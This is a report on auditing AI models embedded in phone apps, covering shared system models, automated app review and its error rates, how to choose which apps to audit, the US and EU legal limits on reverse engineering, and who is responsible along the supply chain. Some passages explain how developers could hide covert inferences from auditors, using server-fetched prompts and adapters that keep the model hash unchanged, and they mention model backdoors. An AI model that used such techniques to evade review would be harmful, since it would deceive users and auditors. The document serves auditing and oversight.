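Auditors can save time where apps share models. *Mind Your Weight(s)* recovered 18 protected models used in 347 apps, or 43% of apps with protected models. At two weeks per test, testing each app separately would take more than 13 years, while testing the 18 models would take 36 weeks.

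System models such as Apple's Core Advanced and Google's Gemini Nano could save even more auditing work, because so many apps can share each model. Their vendors also have far more money for testing than the developer of a small diary app.

Auditors still have to establish which model they are testing, and product names don't reliably identify it. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, explains that Google uses the name Gemini for both a series of models and the assistant on Android phones. Apple's new Siri uses Gemini models but is separate from that assistant, so a clean audit of Google's assistant would provide little evidence about Siri.

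### What a shared model leaves in the app

An app has to give a system model instructions, and those instructions can hide behavior that once required a special model. A diary app, for example, might offer to summarize each entry. It could send the entry to the system model with this instruction: "Summarize this entry and note any sign that the writer is pregnant or in debt." The app would then show the user the summary and keep the note.

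An audit of the system model would find nothing wrong, because the model does what its vendor designed it to do and has the same weights on every phone. The undisclosed behavior is in one sentence of instructions and in the app code that saves the note.

In one respect this helps auditors, because anyone who found that instruction would understand it, whereas nobody can read a purpose from a model's weights. But finding it is difficult. The app could fetch the instruction from the developer's server just before using it, so the copy that a store reviewed wouldn't contain it. The developer could also change it every hour or send it only to certain people. An auditor might notice the megabytes or gigabytes downloaded to replace an embedded model, but this instruction takes up only 78 bytes.

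An article in Communications of the ACM anticipates the problem, noting that local language models allow "reconfigurable analytics at run-time". It suggests certificates for models and stronger enforcement alongside any label that describes an app's AI. A certificate for the system model wouldn't cover the diary app's instruction, so this case would depend mostly on enforcement. An app store could, for instance, require developers to submit their fixed instructions for review, with blanks for the user's text. Honest developers would dislike this because they often reword instructions to get better answers.

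An app may also adjust the shared model with an adapter, or small set of extra weights. In a common design, the adapter leaves the original table of weights $W$ alone and adds the product of two much narrower tables:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If the weight matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If the adapter's two matrices, $B$ and $A$, have only 16 columns and 16 rows respectively, they hold 131,072 weights in total, less than 1% as many. But the adapter can affect every calculation that uses $W$. The shared model's hash stays the same, so an auditor who checks only that hash won't know the app is running an adjusted version. Where a vendor lets developers add their own adapters, the auditor has to test the model with each one.

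A system assistant also complicates audits because other apps supply some of its data. Viticci (2026) explains in *iOS and iPadOS 27* that the iOS 27 version of Siri can retrieve data from Apple's and other companies' apps and take actions in them. A test that uses only Apple's calendar and mail apps may not predict what Siri does with a banking app.

Updates also become more abrupt when apps share a system model. When each app has an embedded model, developers change the models at different times, and a mistake in one affects only that app's users. If 1,000 apps depend on one system model, a single update can change all of them overnight, including apps whose developers have not updated them in years. The vendor can also repair a fault in all of them at once. An auditor may therefore need to recheck 1,000 sets of results on the same day.

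### What automation can do so far

The stores already rely heavily on automation. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had expanded its use of automation in response to the rise in submissions. One studio complained of rejections that seemed automated and were based on inaccurate conclusions. Google (2026) says that its AI-assisted defenses helped keep more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play in 2025, and that Play Protect scans over 350 billion apps a day. Neither company gives an error rate.

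Researchers have published error rates for Mars, a system tested on apps from a large Android store. Yang, Li and colleagues designed it to look for eight kinds of problem, including intrusive advertisements, counterfeit apps and apps that change their function after installation (*Towards Scalable and Interpretable Mobile App Risk Analysis via Large Language Models*, 2025).

Mars gathers evidence from sources such as user reviews, antivirus alerts and records of what the app does on people's phones. Language models examine each kind of evidence separately. Mars pursues a suspicion only if at least two pieces of evidence support it, then compares the app with apps the store has already removed. Finally, it writes a report for a human reviewer.

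The researchers tested Mars on 136 apps that security analysts had already labeled. Mars found 73.7% of the real problems (its recall), and 97.0% of its warnings were correct (its precision). The rules about evidence greatly reduced false warnings. Without Mars's structure, the same language model found about 95% of the problems, but roughly 85% of its warnings were wrong.

Mars was much weaker on illegal features, a category that includes unauthorized data collection, and missed 16 of 28 cases. Yang and colleagues explain that detection in this category depends on user reviews, and that people often notice such features late or don't object to them. For example, apps that offered free calls got good reviews even when the service was illegal.

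On another 2,096 apps, Mars raised 106 warnings, and experts confirmed 87 of them. The experts checked only the apps Mars flagged, so nobody knows how many problems it missed. If its recall was the same as in the first test, the sample had about 118 risky apps and Mars missed about 31 of them.

The language-model part of the work took 24.68 seconds and cost 1.5 cents per app. At that rate, Apple's 378,000 weekly submissions would cost about $5,700 and require 16 such machines. Collecting the evidence would cost extra. If Mars made mistakes at the same rate as in the larger test, people would have to sort through about 19,000 warnings a week, about 3,400 of them false.

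The paper reports a time saving of 60% to 90% for reviewers, but that figure comes from a survey in which 20 security specialists read five sample reports and more than half guessed that Mars would save them that much. Nobody timed them working with and without it, so the actual saving is uncertain.

None of the eight categories concerns a model inside an app. Instagram's photo scoring would probably have passed unnoticed, since it caused no pop-ups, triggered no antivirus alert and gave users nothing to complain about. Mars used a small language model, with about seven billion parameters, so that the store's data could stay on the store's own computers. Today's far more capable models would probably make fewer mistakes with the same evidence, but they would still need evidence about what the app's model does, which Mars doesn't collect.

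Other automated methods do deal with models inside apps. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find AI apps that keyword searches had missed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, cites a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. The review also describes software that uses machine learning to turn compiled models back into readable form, and that recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy in tests. Such software could help auditors examine models that developers have converted into program code, but a company's private design may be harder to recover.

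These methods find and recover models but don't show why an app uses them. An AI agent that could read a compiled program and trace a model's outputs through it would save auditors much more time, because West and colleagues did that part largely by hand. TikTok would be a good test case. The agent would have to discover that the app estimates age and sex and writes the results to an encrypted file, without being told to look for either. It would also need testing on apps with no hidden behavior, because a plausible but invented account of where data goes could take a person days to disprove.

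### Choosing what to audit

As long as careful audits take weeks, auditors will have to leave most apps alone. One way to choose is at random. Suppose auditors examine $n$ apps and find no hidden behavior. If a fraction $p$ of all apps have some, and an audit detects it with probability $s$, the chance of finding none is

$$(1-ps)^n.$$

Suppose audits of a sample of 300 apps find no hidden behavior. If the audits never miss anything, this result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of apps have hidden behavior. If the audits miss half the cases, the limit rises to about 2%.

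Auditing a random sample of apps gives the most direct estimate of how common the problem is, and no developer could count on being left out. But even 1% of the App Store is more than 21,000 apps. A random sample of 300 would have only about a 1-in-7,200 chance of including any particular app, such as Instagram, and auditors would spend most of their effort on apps that few people use.

Auditors could instead start with the apps with the most users. Apple reports that in an average week of 2025, 164,436 apps, less than 8% of the catalog, appeared among the top ten results of at least 1,000 App Store searches. But 1.37 million apps reached the same threshold over the whole year, so a list of prominent apps depends heavily on the period it covers.

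Auditing the most downloaded apps first would protect the most people per app, but popular apps may take the longest to audit. Criminals would also know to hide in less popular apps. The Google Play apps that carried the SparkCat malware had far too few downloads to be among the first audited.

Auditors could also choose apps by sensitivity, giving priority to those that are for children or that handle faces, health or money. They could check which apps ask for the camera or photo library without tracing any code. That might have led them to a food delivery app that wanted access to people's photos. But many ordinary apps ask for the same access, and the sensitive part may be an inference that nobody outside the company knows about. Without knowing about the 512 scores, an auditor would have had little reason to treat choosing a photo for a Reel as more sensitive than choosing one for a message.

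An article in Communications of the ACM proposes a label stating what data a local model analyzes, how often, what triggers the analysis, and the model's outputs and purpose. Auditors could, for example, search the labels for every app that estimates age. The researchers expect developers to have trouble filling in the labels accurately, as they already do with privacy labels. A dishonest developer would omit the details that would prompt an audit.

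Auditors can combine the number of users with the chance of a problem and the cost of looking. If an app has $N$ users, a chance $p$ of hidden behavior and an audit that takes $c$ weeks, the expected number of affected users per week of work is

$$\frac{Np}{c}.$$

A hypothetical app with 100 million users, a 1% chance of hidden behavior and code that takes a year to trace gives about 19,000 expected affected users per week of auditing. Another with 200,000 users, a 20% chance and a two-week audit gives 20,000, so it is just as good a choice despite having 500 times fewer users. The chance of hidden behavior, $p$, is mostly guesswork until somebody has audited a random sample. The formula also treats all harm as equal, though losing one's savings is much worse than getting an odd caption suggestion.

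Auditing shared components is the most efficient way to find some problems. If a face model from one supplier is less accurate for some groups, an auditor can find the problem once and warn the developers of every app that uses the model. The same is true of a backdoor, if a detector can find it. But such an audit would miss faults in retrained copies, and it would miss apps that misuse a model with no faults, as the apps containing SparkCat did.

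Auditors could therefore reasonably test system models and widely shared embedded models first, then spend most of their remaining time on how individual apps use them. They could choose those apps through random sampling weighted by downloads, so that an app with 1% of all downloads has a 1% chance of selection at each draw. Popular apps would be selected often, but small developers could not rule out an audit. This method would still rarely select apps like the ones that carried SparkCat, so auditors should keep some time for small apps that ask for more data than their features seem to need.

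## Are outsiders allowed to examine these models?

Some ways of examining these models may break a contract or a law. The main barriers are license terms that forbid reverse engineering, copyright rules that protect technical locks, and computer misuse laws. How much each matters depends on the auditor's method. Simon left Apple's model files unopened because of its license, and West and colleagues tested TikTok's and Instagram's models without copying the weights, partly for legal reasons.

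### License terms

Apple's software license forbids users to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble, attempt to derive the source code of, decrypt" or modify its software. On a plain reading, that rules out taking Core Advanced apart to study its weights. The clause doesn't mention typing prompts or measuring power use. It makes an exception where the law overrides the ban, which matters mostly in Europe.

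App developers can add their own terms. Apple's default license, which covers App Store apps whose developers don't write one, also forbids reverse engineering. Someone auditing a model inside an iPhone app may therefore have accepted separate bans from two companies.

Breaking a license normally leads to a civil lawsuit at worst, not a criminal charge. US courts do enforce these terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an appeals court upheld a ban on reverse engineering against a company that had studied a rival's design software and released a competing product. A court might treat a researcher who publishes error rates differently from a competitor, but few researchers would want to pay for the lawsuit needed to settle the question.

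### Breaking a lock in the United States

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Encryption on a model file could be such a measure, so an auditor who decrypts the file could break the law even if they own the phone and don't sell or share anything. The copyright holder can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private gain.

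Section 1201 may not cover a lock that protects only a model's weights. The law applies only to copyrighted works, US copyright requires a human author, and an automated process produces the weights. A company could argue that its engineers made creative choices in training, or that the same lock also protects the app's code, which copyright covers.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers won an exemption in 2015, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The exemption covers work on a lawfully acquired device, solely for good-faith "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers must set up the work to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to make the devices or their users safer.

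The exemption has limits that matter for large-scale audits. The Librarian can exempt breaking a lock but not distributing the tools to do it, so one audit team may not be free to give its software to the next. The legal guide *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) points out that an exemption also does not excuse breach of contract, unauthorized access to a computer or theft of a trade secret. An auditor could therefore comply with copyright law and still breach Apple's license.

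The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) also lists an exemption for phone owners who "jailbreak" their phones, or remove restrictions on software, to add or remove apps. This exemption might help a researcher install monitoring software, but it doesn't clearly cover a separate lock that a developer has put on a model.

Congress also wrote a permanent privacy exception into section 1201. It lets people find and disable software that secretly collects personal information about their online activities. The exception fits Instagram's photo scoring poorly, because choosing a photo from the phone's storage is not obviously an online activity, and because an auditor wants to study and report the scoring, while the exception covers only finding and disabling it.

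### Why a bias test may not count as security research

Suppose a bank's app uses an encrypted model to check customers' faces. An auditor might want to know whether a printed photo can fool the model, whether it rejects dark-skinned customers more often, and whether it also estimates customers' ages for marketing. If a printed photo can open someone's account, that is a security flaw. Unequal rejection rates are a fault too, but they can occur without an attack. The age estimates may be working as the bank intended.

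To qualify for the exemption, the research itself has to concern a security flaw or vulnerability. The auditor could argue that the last two harm users and that the exemption mentions users' safety, but the definition includes safety only as a purpose for the results. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* also warns that tests for bias may fall outside "security".

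The word "solely" complicates a general audit. Someone looking for hidden behavior doesn't know in advance whether they'll find a backdoor, which is a security matter, or an undisclosed list of photo labels, which may not be. If they say they are looking for both, their purpose is mixed from the start.

In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for an exemption that would have removed much of this doubt by covering research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. The Librarian of Congress refused it, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

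Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the Register at the time, accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters but found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register consults on these exemptions, had made a different recommendation.

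The Center for Cybersecurity Policy nevertheless called the reasoning good news, because the Copyright Office also made clear that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201 by themselves. The Hacking Policy Council, which the Center runs, had asked for that clarification, so the Center had some reason to present the outcome favorably. But the clarification does help people who test chatbots. Testers don't bypass an access control just by typing a clever prompt, although a company can still close their accounts for it.

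That reasoning works less well for a model on a phone, because the auditor already has the file and needs no account to keep it. If the file is encrypted, the obstacle is the encryption itself, which section 1201 covers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The 2024 decision therefore leaves auditors fairly free to run black-box tests but much less free to read protected weights.

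### The next rulemaking

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemption rulemaking. On October 28, 2026, it announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption but one (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

The security research exemption is among those due for renewal. Computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin requested its renewal in their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

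The Copyright Office renewed every repair exemption except the one for medical devices, which shows how an exemption can become less secure. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that a court rejected the device makers' challenge to that exemption on September 1. Opponents then gave the Office new evidence, including an argument that a machine's servicing software is a separate work from the software that treats patients, with its own locks and license. The Office decided that the exemption needed a full review. An AI company could make much the same argument about an app and the model inside it.

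The Office grouped the remaining petitions and the contested renewal into ten proposed classes. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Hearings will follow in the spring (Van der Sar, *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*).

The classes Gayed names include repair, video games and captioning, but not research into AI bias. One proposal comes close to the subject of hidden behavior, since it would let people jailbreak smart TVs to remove automatic content recognition, software that identifies what they are watching. But it is about removing the software, not studying it.

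Existing exemptions let academic researchers at nonprofit institutions bypass the digital locks on books and films for text and data mining. Gayed quotes the Office as confirming that this includes compiling training data for AI models. A university team may therefore have a clearer right to unlock a library of novels to train a model than to unlock a finished model to check it for bias.

### Computer-misuse law

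The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has been given. Auditors who test a model on their own phones have a good defense, since they can authorize themselves. The legal risk is greater if the test reaches the company's servers, for instance to learn what happens to a model's scores after the app uploads them.

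In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that misusing permitted access to a computer does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police officer had taken money to search a license-plate database that he was entitled to use. The Court left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided a year earlier, researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the hacking law.

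Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy uses the copyright exemption's definition of that research, so it also doesn't cover research into bias or undisclosed use. Companies can still sue researchers themselves.

### Apple v. Corellium

Apple tested some of these limits in court when it sued Corellium in August 2019. Corellium sold virtual iPhones, which run Apple's iOS software on other computers so that security researchers can pause it, inspect its files and trace what it does. Apple accused Corellium of copying iOS and, later, of supplying tools to get around its locks.

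In December 2020, a federal judge in Florida ruled that Corellium's copying of iOS was fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. He did not accept that fair use also excused getting around Apple's locks, and left Apple's claim about that for trial. Apple and Corellium settled the claim in August 2021, before any court decided it.

Apple appealed the fair-use ruling. In May 2023, an appeals court agreed with the judge that Corellium's use of iOS was fair, because Corellium had turned the software into something useful for research. The court sent other questions back to him, including whether Corellium had infringed Apple's copyright in icons and wallpapers. The companies settled the rest in December 2023 on confidential terms.

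The outcome helps auditors because the features at issue are much like the ones they need to watch a model run. But the appeals court did not publish its opinion as binding precedent, and fair use is a defense only against a claim of copying. It doesn't give auditors the right to decrypt a model or ignore a license.

### What European law allows

EU law gives lawful users of a program the right to observe, study and test how it works while they run it, and a license can't take this right away. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court applied this right to a company that had bought a rival's software and studied its behavior to write a compatible product, despite license terms limiting how it could use the software.

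Simon's measurements and most black-box tests would clearly fall within this right. Attaching monitoring software to a running app is less clearly covered, because the right extends only to the ordinary acts of loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program.

Much tighter rules apply to decompiling, which means turning a finished program back into something like its source code. EU law allows it where it is indispensable for making another program work with the first. The person may decompile only the parts needed for this, and may not use what they learn for other purposes, such as an audit report.

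In *Top System* (2021), the same court allowed a lawful buyer to decompile a program to correct errors that stopped it from working properly. That could cover decompiling a face filter that crashes. It probably wouldn't cover looking for an undisclosed age estimate, because a program can estimate age without malfunctioning. All these rules also concern computer programs, and it is arguable whether a file of weights is one.

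The Digital Services Act offers researchers a different route. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok and Instagram, to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as risks to children. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

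A researcher could plausibly use this route to ask TikTok for its accuracy tests of a face model, or for records of how it uses age estimates. The route is much less suited to examining the model on the phone. The company can object that it has no access to scores that never leave the device, or that disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The regulator then decides. The law doesn't give researchers a right to unlock the model themselves, and it doesn't cover the many apps with fewer users.

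### Access with the company's permission

Apple lends selected researchers a special iPhone that lets them run their own tools without first defeating its security. The loan lasts a year and is renewable. Applicants need a record of finding security problems, which would exclude many people who study bias.

Researchers who use the phone must report any vulnerability to Apple and may not discuss it until a date Apple sets. When Apple announced these terms in 2020, members of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, said they probably couldn't take part because their policy was to publish after 90 days. A delay makes sense while Apple repairs a flaw that criminals could use, but it would be harder to justify if the finding were that Apple had failed to disclose something.

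Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Apple raised its top award to $2 million and said it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020. These sums are for serious attacks, such as taking over a phone remotely.

Researchers generally won't earn a reward for reporting undisclosed model behavior alone. If an app's model accessed photos without the user's permission, that would be a flaw in the phone's protections, and Apple might well pay for the report. If the user had granted access and the app scored the photos for 512 concepts, the protections would have worked correctly. A report of a backdoor that an outsider could exploit is more likely to earn a reward, though the developer might not pay if it had planted the backdoor itself.

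The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that companies' policies for receiving reports of flaws generally exclude algorithmic flaws. Google's bounty program for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for exploits such as tricking an AI system into leaking someone's data. Google directs complaints about a model's content to ordinary user feedback instead.

Companies have occasionally paid for the kind of findings auditors look for. In 2019, Google announced rewards of up to $50,000 for evidence that Android apps were misusing people's data, such as by using it for purposes they hadn't agreed to. Two years later, Twitter published its image-cropping model and held a contest to find bias in it. Entrants didn't have to bypass any protections, because Twitter had given them the model. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the model favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

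### Reasons for restriction, and a safe harbor

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Weights can be valuable trade secrets, and a readable model can help criminals fool an identity check. In the Corellium case, Apple also argued that people could use the virtual phones to find flaws and sell them instead of reporting them.

These reasons apply only weakly to black-box tests, which don't extract the model's weights. Criminals are unlikely to obey a license, so a ban on reverse engineering mostly deters people who care about complying with it.

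*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The proposal covers bias and other harms as well as security, so it would fill the gap in the copyright exemption.

The paper mainly addresses chatbots and other hosted systems. For an on-device model, the promise about accounts matters less, and the promise not to sue would have to cover decryption and the license. Several companies would also have to make that promise. TikTok could promise not to sue over its face model, but it couldn't waive Apple's license for the phone, and a supplier might own the model.

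A law could bind all app companies at once. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for security vulnerabilities without permission, if they act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary and promptly report their findings to the organization and the national cybersecurity center. But the law covers only vulnerabilities. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies and would gain from more testing, unsuccessfully asked the US Copyright Office to extend the exemption for security research to AI safety research.

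If US officials ever grant such an exemption, they might attach conditions like those in the one for text and data mining. Universities that unlock books and films under that exemption have to keep the copies secure. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended letting copyright owners' trade associations ask how they do it. Publishers had complained that none of ten institutions they contacted would confirm its safeguards. The universities' supporters replied that they knew of no breach. Auditors holding decrypted models could expect the same argument, and agreeing on a security standard beforehand would strengthen their position.

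## Who is responsible for what an embedded model does?

The companies that build and sell an app don't need a copyright exemption to find out what its model does. But a model may pass through several companies before it reaches a phone, and each may know only part of what it does.

### From the trainer to the phone

In a hypothetical app that turns selfies into cartoons, a university lab trained the face model and published its weights. Someone else quantized the model for phones and posted the smaller file. A company then built that file into a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that developers add to their apps. The kit finds the eyes and mouth for the cartoon and also estimates the person's age. A two-person studio bought the kit, made the app and submitted it to Apple.

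| Who | What they can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | The training data and method | The original weights, but not copies already in use |
| Converter | The original file and how the conversion rounded it | The quantized file |
| Kit maker | Every output of the model, and what the kit does with it | The model, the kit's code and what the developer gets to see |
| App developer | When the app calls the kit, and what it does with the results | Whether to use the kit, and what to tell users |
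| Store | The submitted app and the developer's explanations | Whether people can download the app |
| Operating-system vendor | Which photos and sensors the app opens | Permissions, and the reports that users see |

The studio may never find out about the age estimate, because the kit returns only a finished cartoon. The lab may know that the model can estimate age but has never heard of the app. If the kit uploads the ages, its maker may be the only company that knows about the upload.

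Repairs are slow for the same reason. If the lab finds that its model works badly on dark skin, it can publish better weights, but the converter, the kit maker and the studio all have to adopt them before any user benefits. Apple could stop new downloads of the app within hours but couldn't repair the model.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, published recommendations for mobile apps in September 2024. They give separate advice to publishers, developers, software development kit (SDK) providers, operating-system vendors and app stores, but have no separate category for companies that train or convert models.

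### What EU law requires

Six EU laws matter most, and some of them apply in stages.

| Law | When it applies |
|---|---|
| ePrivacy Directive, rule on storing or reading data on a device | Consent required since May 2011 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since May 25, 2018 |
| Digital Services Act | Largest platforms since August 2023, others since February 17, 2024 |
| AI Act | Bans since February 2, 2025; general-purpose models since August 2, 2025; most other rules since August 2, 2026; listed high-risk uses from December 2, 2027; high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028 |
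| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after December 9, 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the two high-risk dates when it amended the AI Act in July. It postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late.

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For the cartoon, the controller is the studio. If the kit maker collects ages for its own purposes, it is a controller too, but the studio may still share responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's highest court held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, though not for what Facebook did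 with it afterwards.

The same court ruled in 2018, in a case about notes taken by Jehovah's Witnesses, that an organization can be a controller without having access to the data. A developer who decides that an app should estimate ages has arguably decided why and how to process a face. The studio could therefore be a controller even if the ages never leave the phone, though it could argue that it isn't processing anything in that case.

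Under the AI Act, a company's duties for an app depend mainly on what the app's AI is for. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems meant for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that predictably make such images and lack reasonable safeguards. These bans cover the "nudify" apps that Apple's reviewers missed. Makers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build on those models. System models such as Gemini Nano probably count as general-purpose, but a small face model is unlikely to.

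The age estimate might count as biometric categorization, sorting people into groups using data about their bodies. Since August 2026, organizations that use such a system have had to tell the people exposed to it. The Act excludes a feature that is a minor part of another service and technically necessary to it, and its preamble lists face filters on social networks as an example. TikTok could rely on that exception for finding a face, but would have more trouble relying on it for an estimate of age or sex that the filter doesn't need.

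Biometric categorization by sensitive or protected characteristics is also on the list of high-risk uses, so stricter duties will apply from December 2027. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system will have to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The cartoon studio couldn't demand this from the lab even if its app counted as high-risk, because the rule exempts suppliers that publish components other than general-purpose models under an open-source license. The duties also won't apply to systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

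The European Union has made its AI Office the sole enforcer of the AI Act for AI built into the largest platforms, such as TikTok and Instagram. The Office can order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain it, and can appoint independent auditors. A company that ignores an information order faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. West and colleagues had no such powers when they tried to find out what Instagram did with its ten scores. But the Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, and few of the Act's rules apply to a photo labeler that is neither banned nor high-risk.

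The Cyber Resilience Act covers apps and other software sold in the EU. A developer who learns of a severe security incident, or of a flaw that attackers are using, must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. This reporting rule applies to older apps too. From December 2027, developers must also take care that third-party components don't make their apps less secure, and keep a list of at least the main ones. The cartoon app's list would have to include the kit, but perhaps not the model inside it.

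The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Someone harmed by a defective app won't have to prove that the developer was careless, and can also claim against the maker of a defective component. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. This could help a person injured by a model that outsiders can't inspect. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own, so the directive would do little about most of the hidden behavior that researchers have found.

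The European Commission designated the App Store and Google Play as very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act in April 2023, so each must assess and reduce the risks its service creates and pay for an independent audit every year. But a store isn't liable for an illegal app it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. None of these laws makes operating-system vendors monitor the models inside other companies' apps, though they are responsible for their own system models.

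### What US law requires

The main federal protection is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces and which covers local models as well as servers. The FTC judges a promise by what a reasonable customer would understand from it, so an app that promised to keep photos on the phone and then sent out descriptions of them could be deceptive even though the promise was literally true.

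In 2021, the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The company had said it wouldn't use face recognition unless users turned it on. The FTC alleged that this was true only in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU, and that face recognition was on by default for everyone else until April 2019. Everalbum had to delete the face data it had collected without consent, along with the models it had trained on users' photos.

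That case depended on a false statement. If a company says nothing about a model, the FTC has to show that the omission misled people or that the practice was unfair, which requires substantial harm. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the FTC isn't independent of the White House, according to That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law*, so the agency's priorities may now change more with each president.

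Illinois has one of the strictest state laws on biometric privacy. Since 2008, companies there have needed written permission to collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for at least $1,000. TikTok paid $92 million to settle privacy lawsuits that included claims under this law, without admitting wrongdoing.

Keeping biometric data on the phone can defeat a privacy claim. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over Face ID and Touch ID because Apple didn't possess or collect the face and fingerprint data on users' own phones. A developer whose model estimated ages locally could make the same argument. However, Apple's users had chosen to turn on Face ID and knew what it did, which may not be true of that developer's users.

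Hanff counts 23 states whose general privacy laws rely on people opting out. That approach works better for data sales than for hidden models, because people can't opt out of an age estimate they don't know about.

### SparkCat

The SparkCat malware used Google's text-recognition model to search photos for cryptocurrency recovery phrases. The model itself was harmless, which makes the case a useful test of the AI Act and product liability law. Neither provides much basis for holding Google responsible for how thieves used the model.

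The thieves broke criminal law, but victims may never find them, and the app's developer is easier to find. Under the GDPR, a victim can claim compensation from a controller that broke the rules, unless the controller proves that it was in no way responsible. A developer who added the malicious kit deliberately would clearly be liable. A developer who had been fooled could point out that, unlike the website owner in *Fashion ID*, they didn't know what the code they added was for. The outcome would probably depend on how carefully the developer had checked the kit.

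If developers selling in the EU discovered a similar kit today, they would have 24 hours to send the first warning. One developer's report could help the authorities warn others who had used the same kit. But the duty begins only when the developer learns of the problem, and SparkCat went unnoticed for most of a year.

The stores would probably escape liability in Europe if they removed the apps promptly after learning about them. US law protects them too. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people sued Apple after losing cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app from the App Store. A federal appeals court ruled that Apple was immune from claims over publishing the app. The court did not extend that immunity to Apple's own statements about its store's safety, but found that the customers hadn't described the alleged deception specifically enough.

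### Chrome's unrequested model

In the Chrome case, Google trained the model, built the browser and delivered the file, so it was clearly responsible. The dispute is about whether it needed permission.

Hanff's main argument, on That Privacy Guy, relies on Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. A company needs a user's consent to store information on their device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. (There is another exception for transmitting communications.) The rule covers any information, not just personal data, so a file of weights seems to qualify. Hanff's test profile had received no human input, so nobody had consented or asked for an AI feature in that profile. He concludes that the model wasn't strictly necessary because Chrome works without it.

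Google's defenders, who according to Doolpa (2026) are mostly Chromium contributors and former Google employees, dispute the last step. They replied that the model supports local scam detection and that Chrome delivers it like any other component update. Their objection is reasonable, because browsers constantly install security fixes that nobody has specifically requested, and a very strict reading of Article 5(3) could require a consent box for each one.

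But the scam detection argument applies to only some users. PPC Land reports that Google put the model into Enhanced Protection, an opt-in Chrome security mode. Someone who turns it on has arguably requested the scam detector and whatever it needs. That is much harder to argue for someone who kept the default settings, especially since the model also helps people write.

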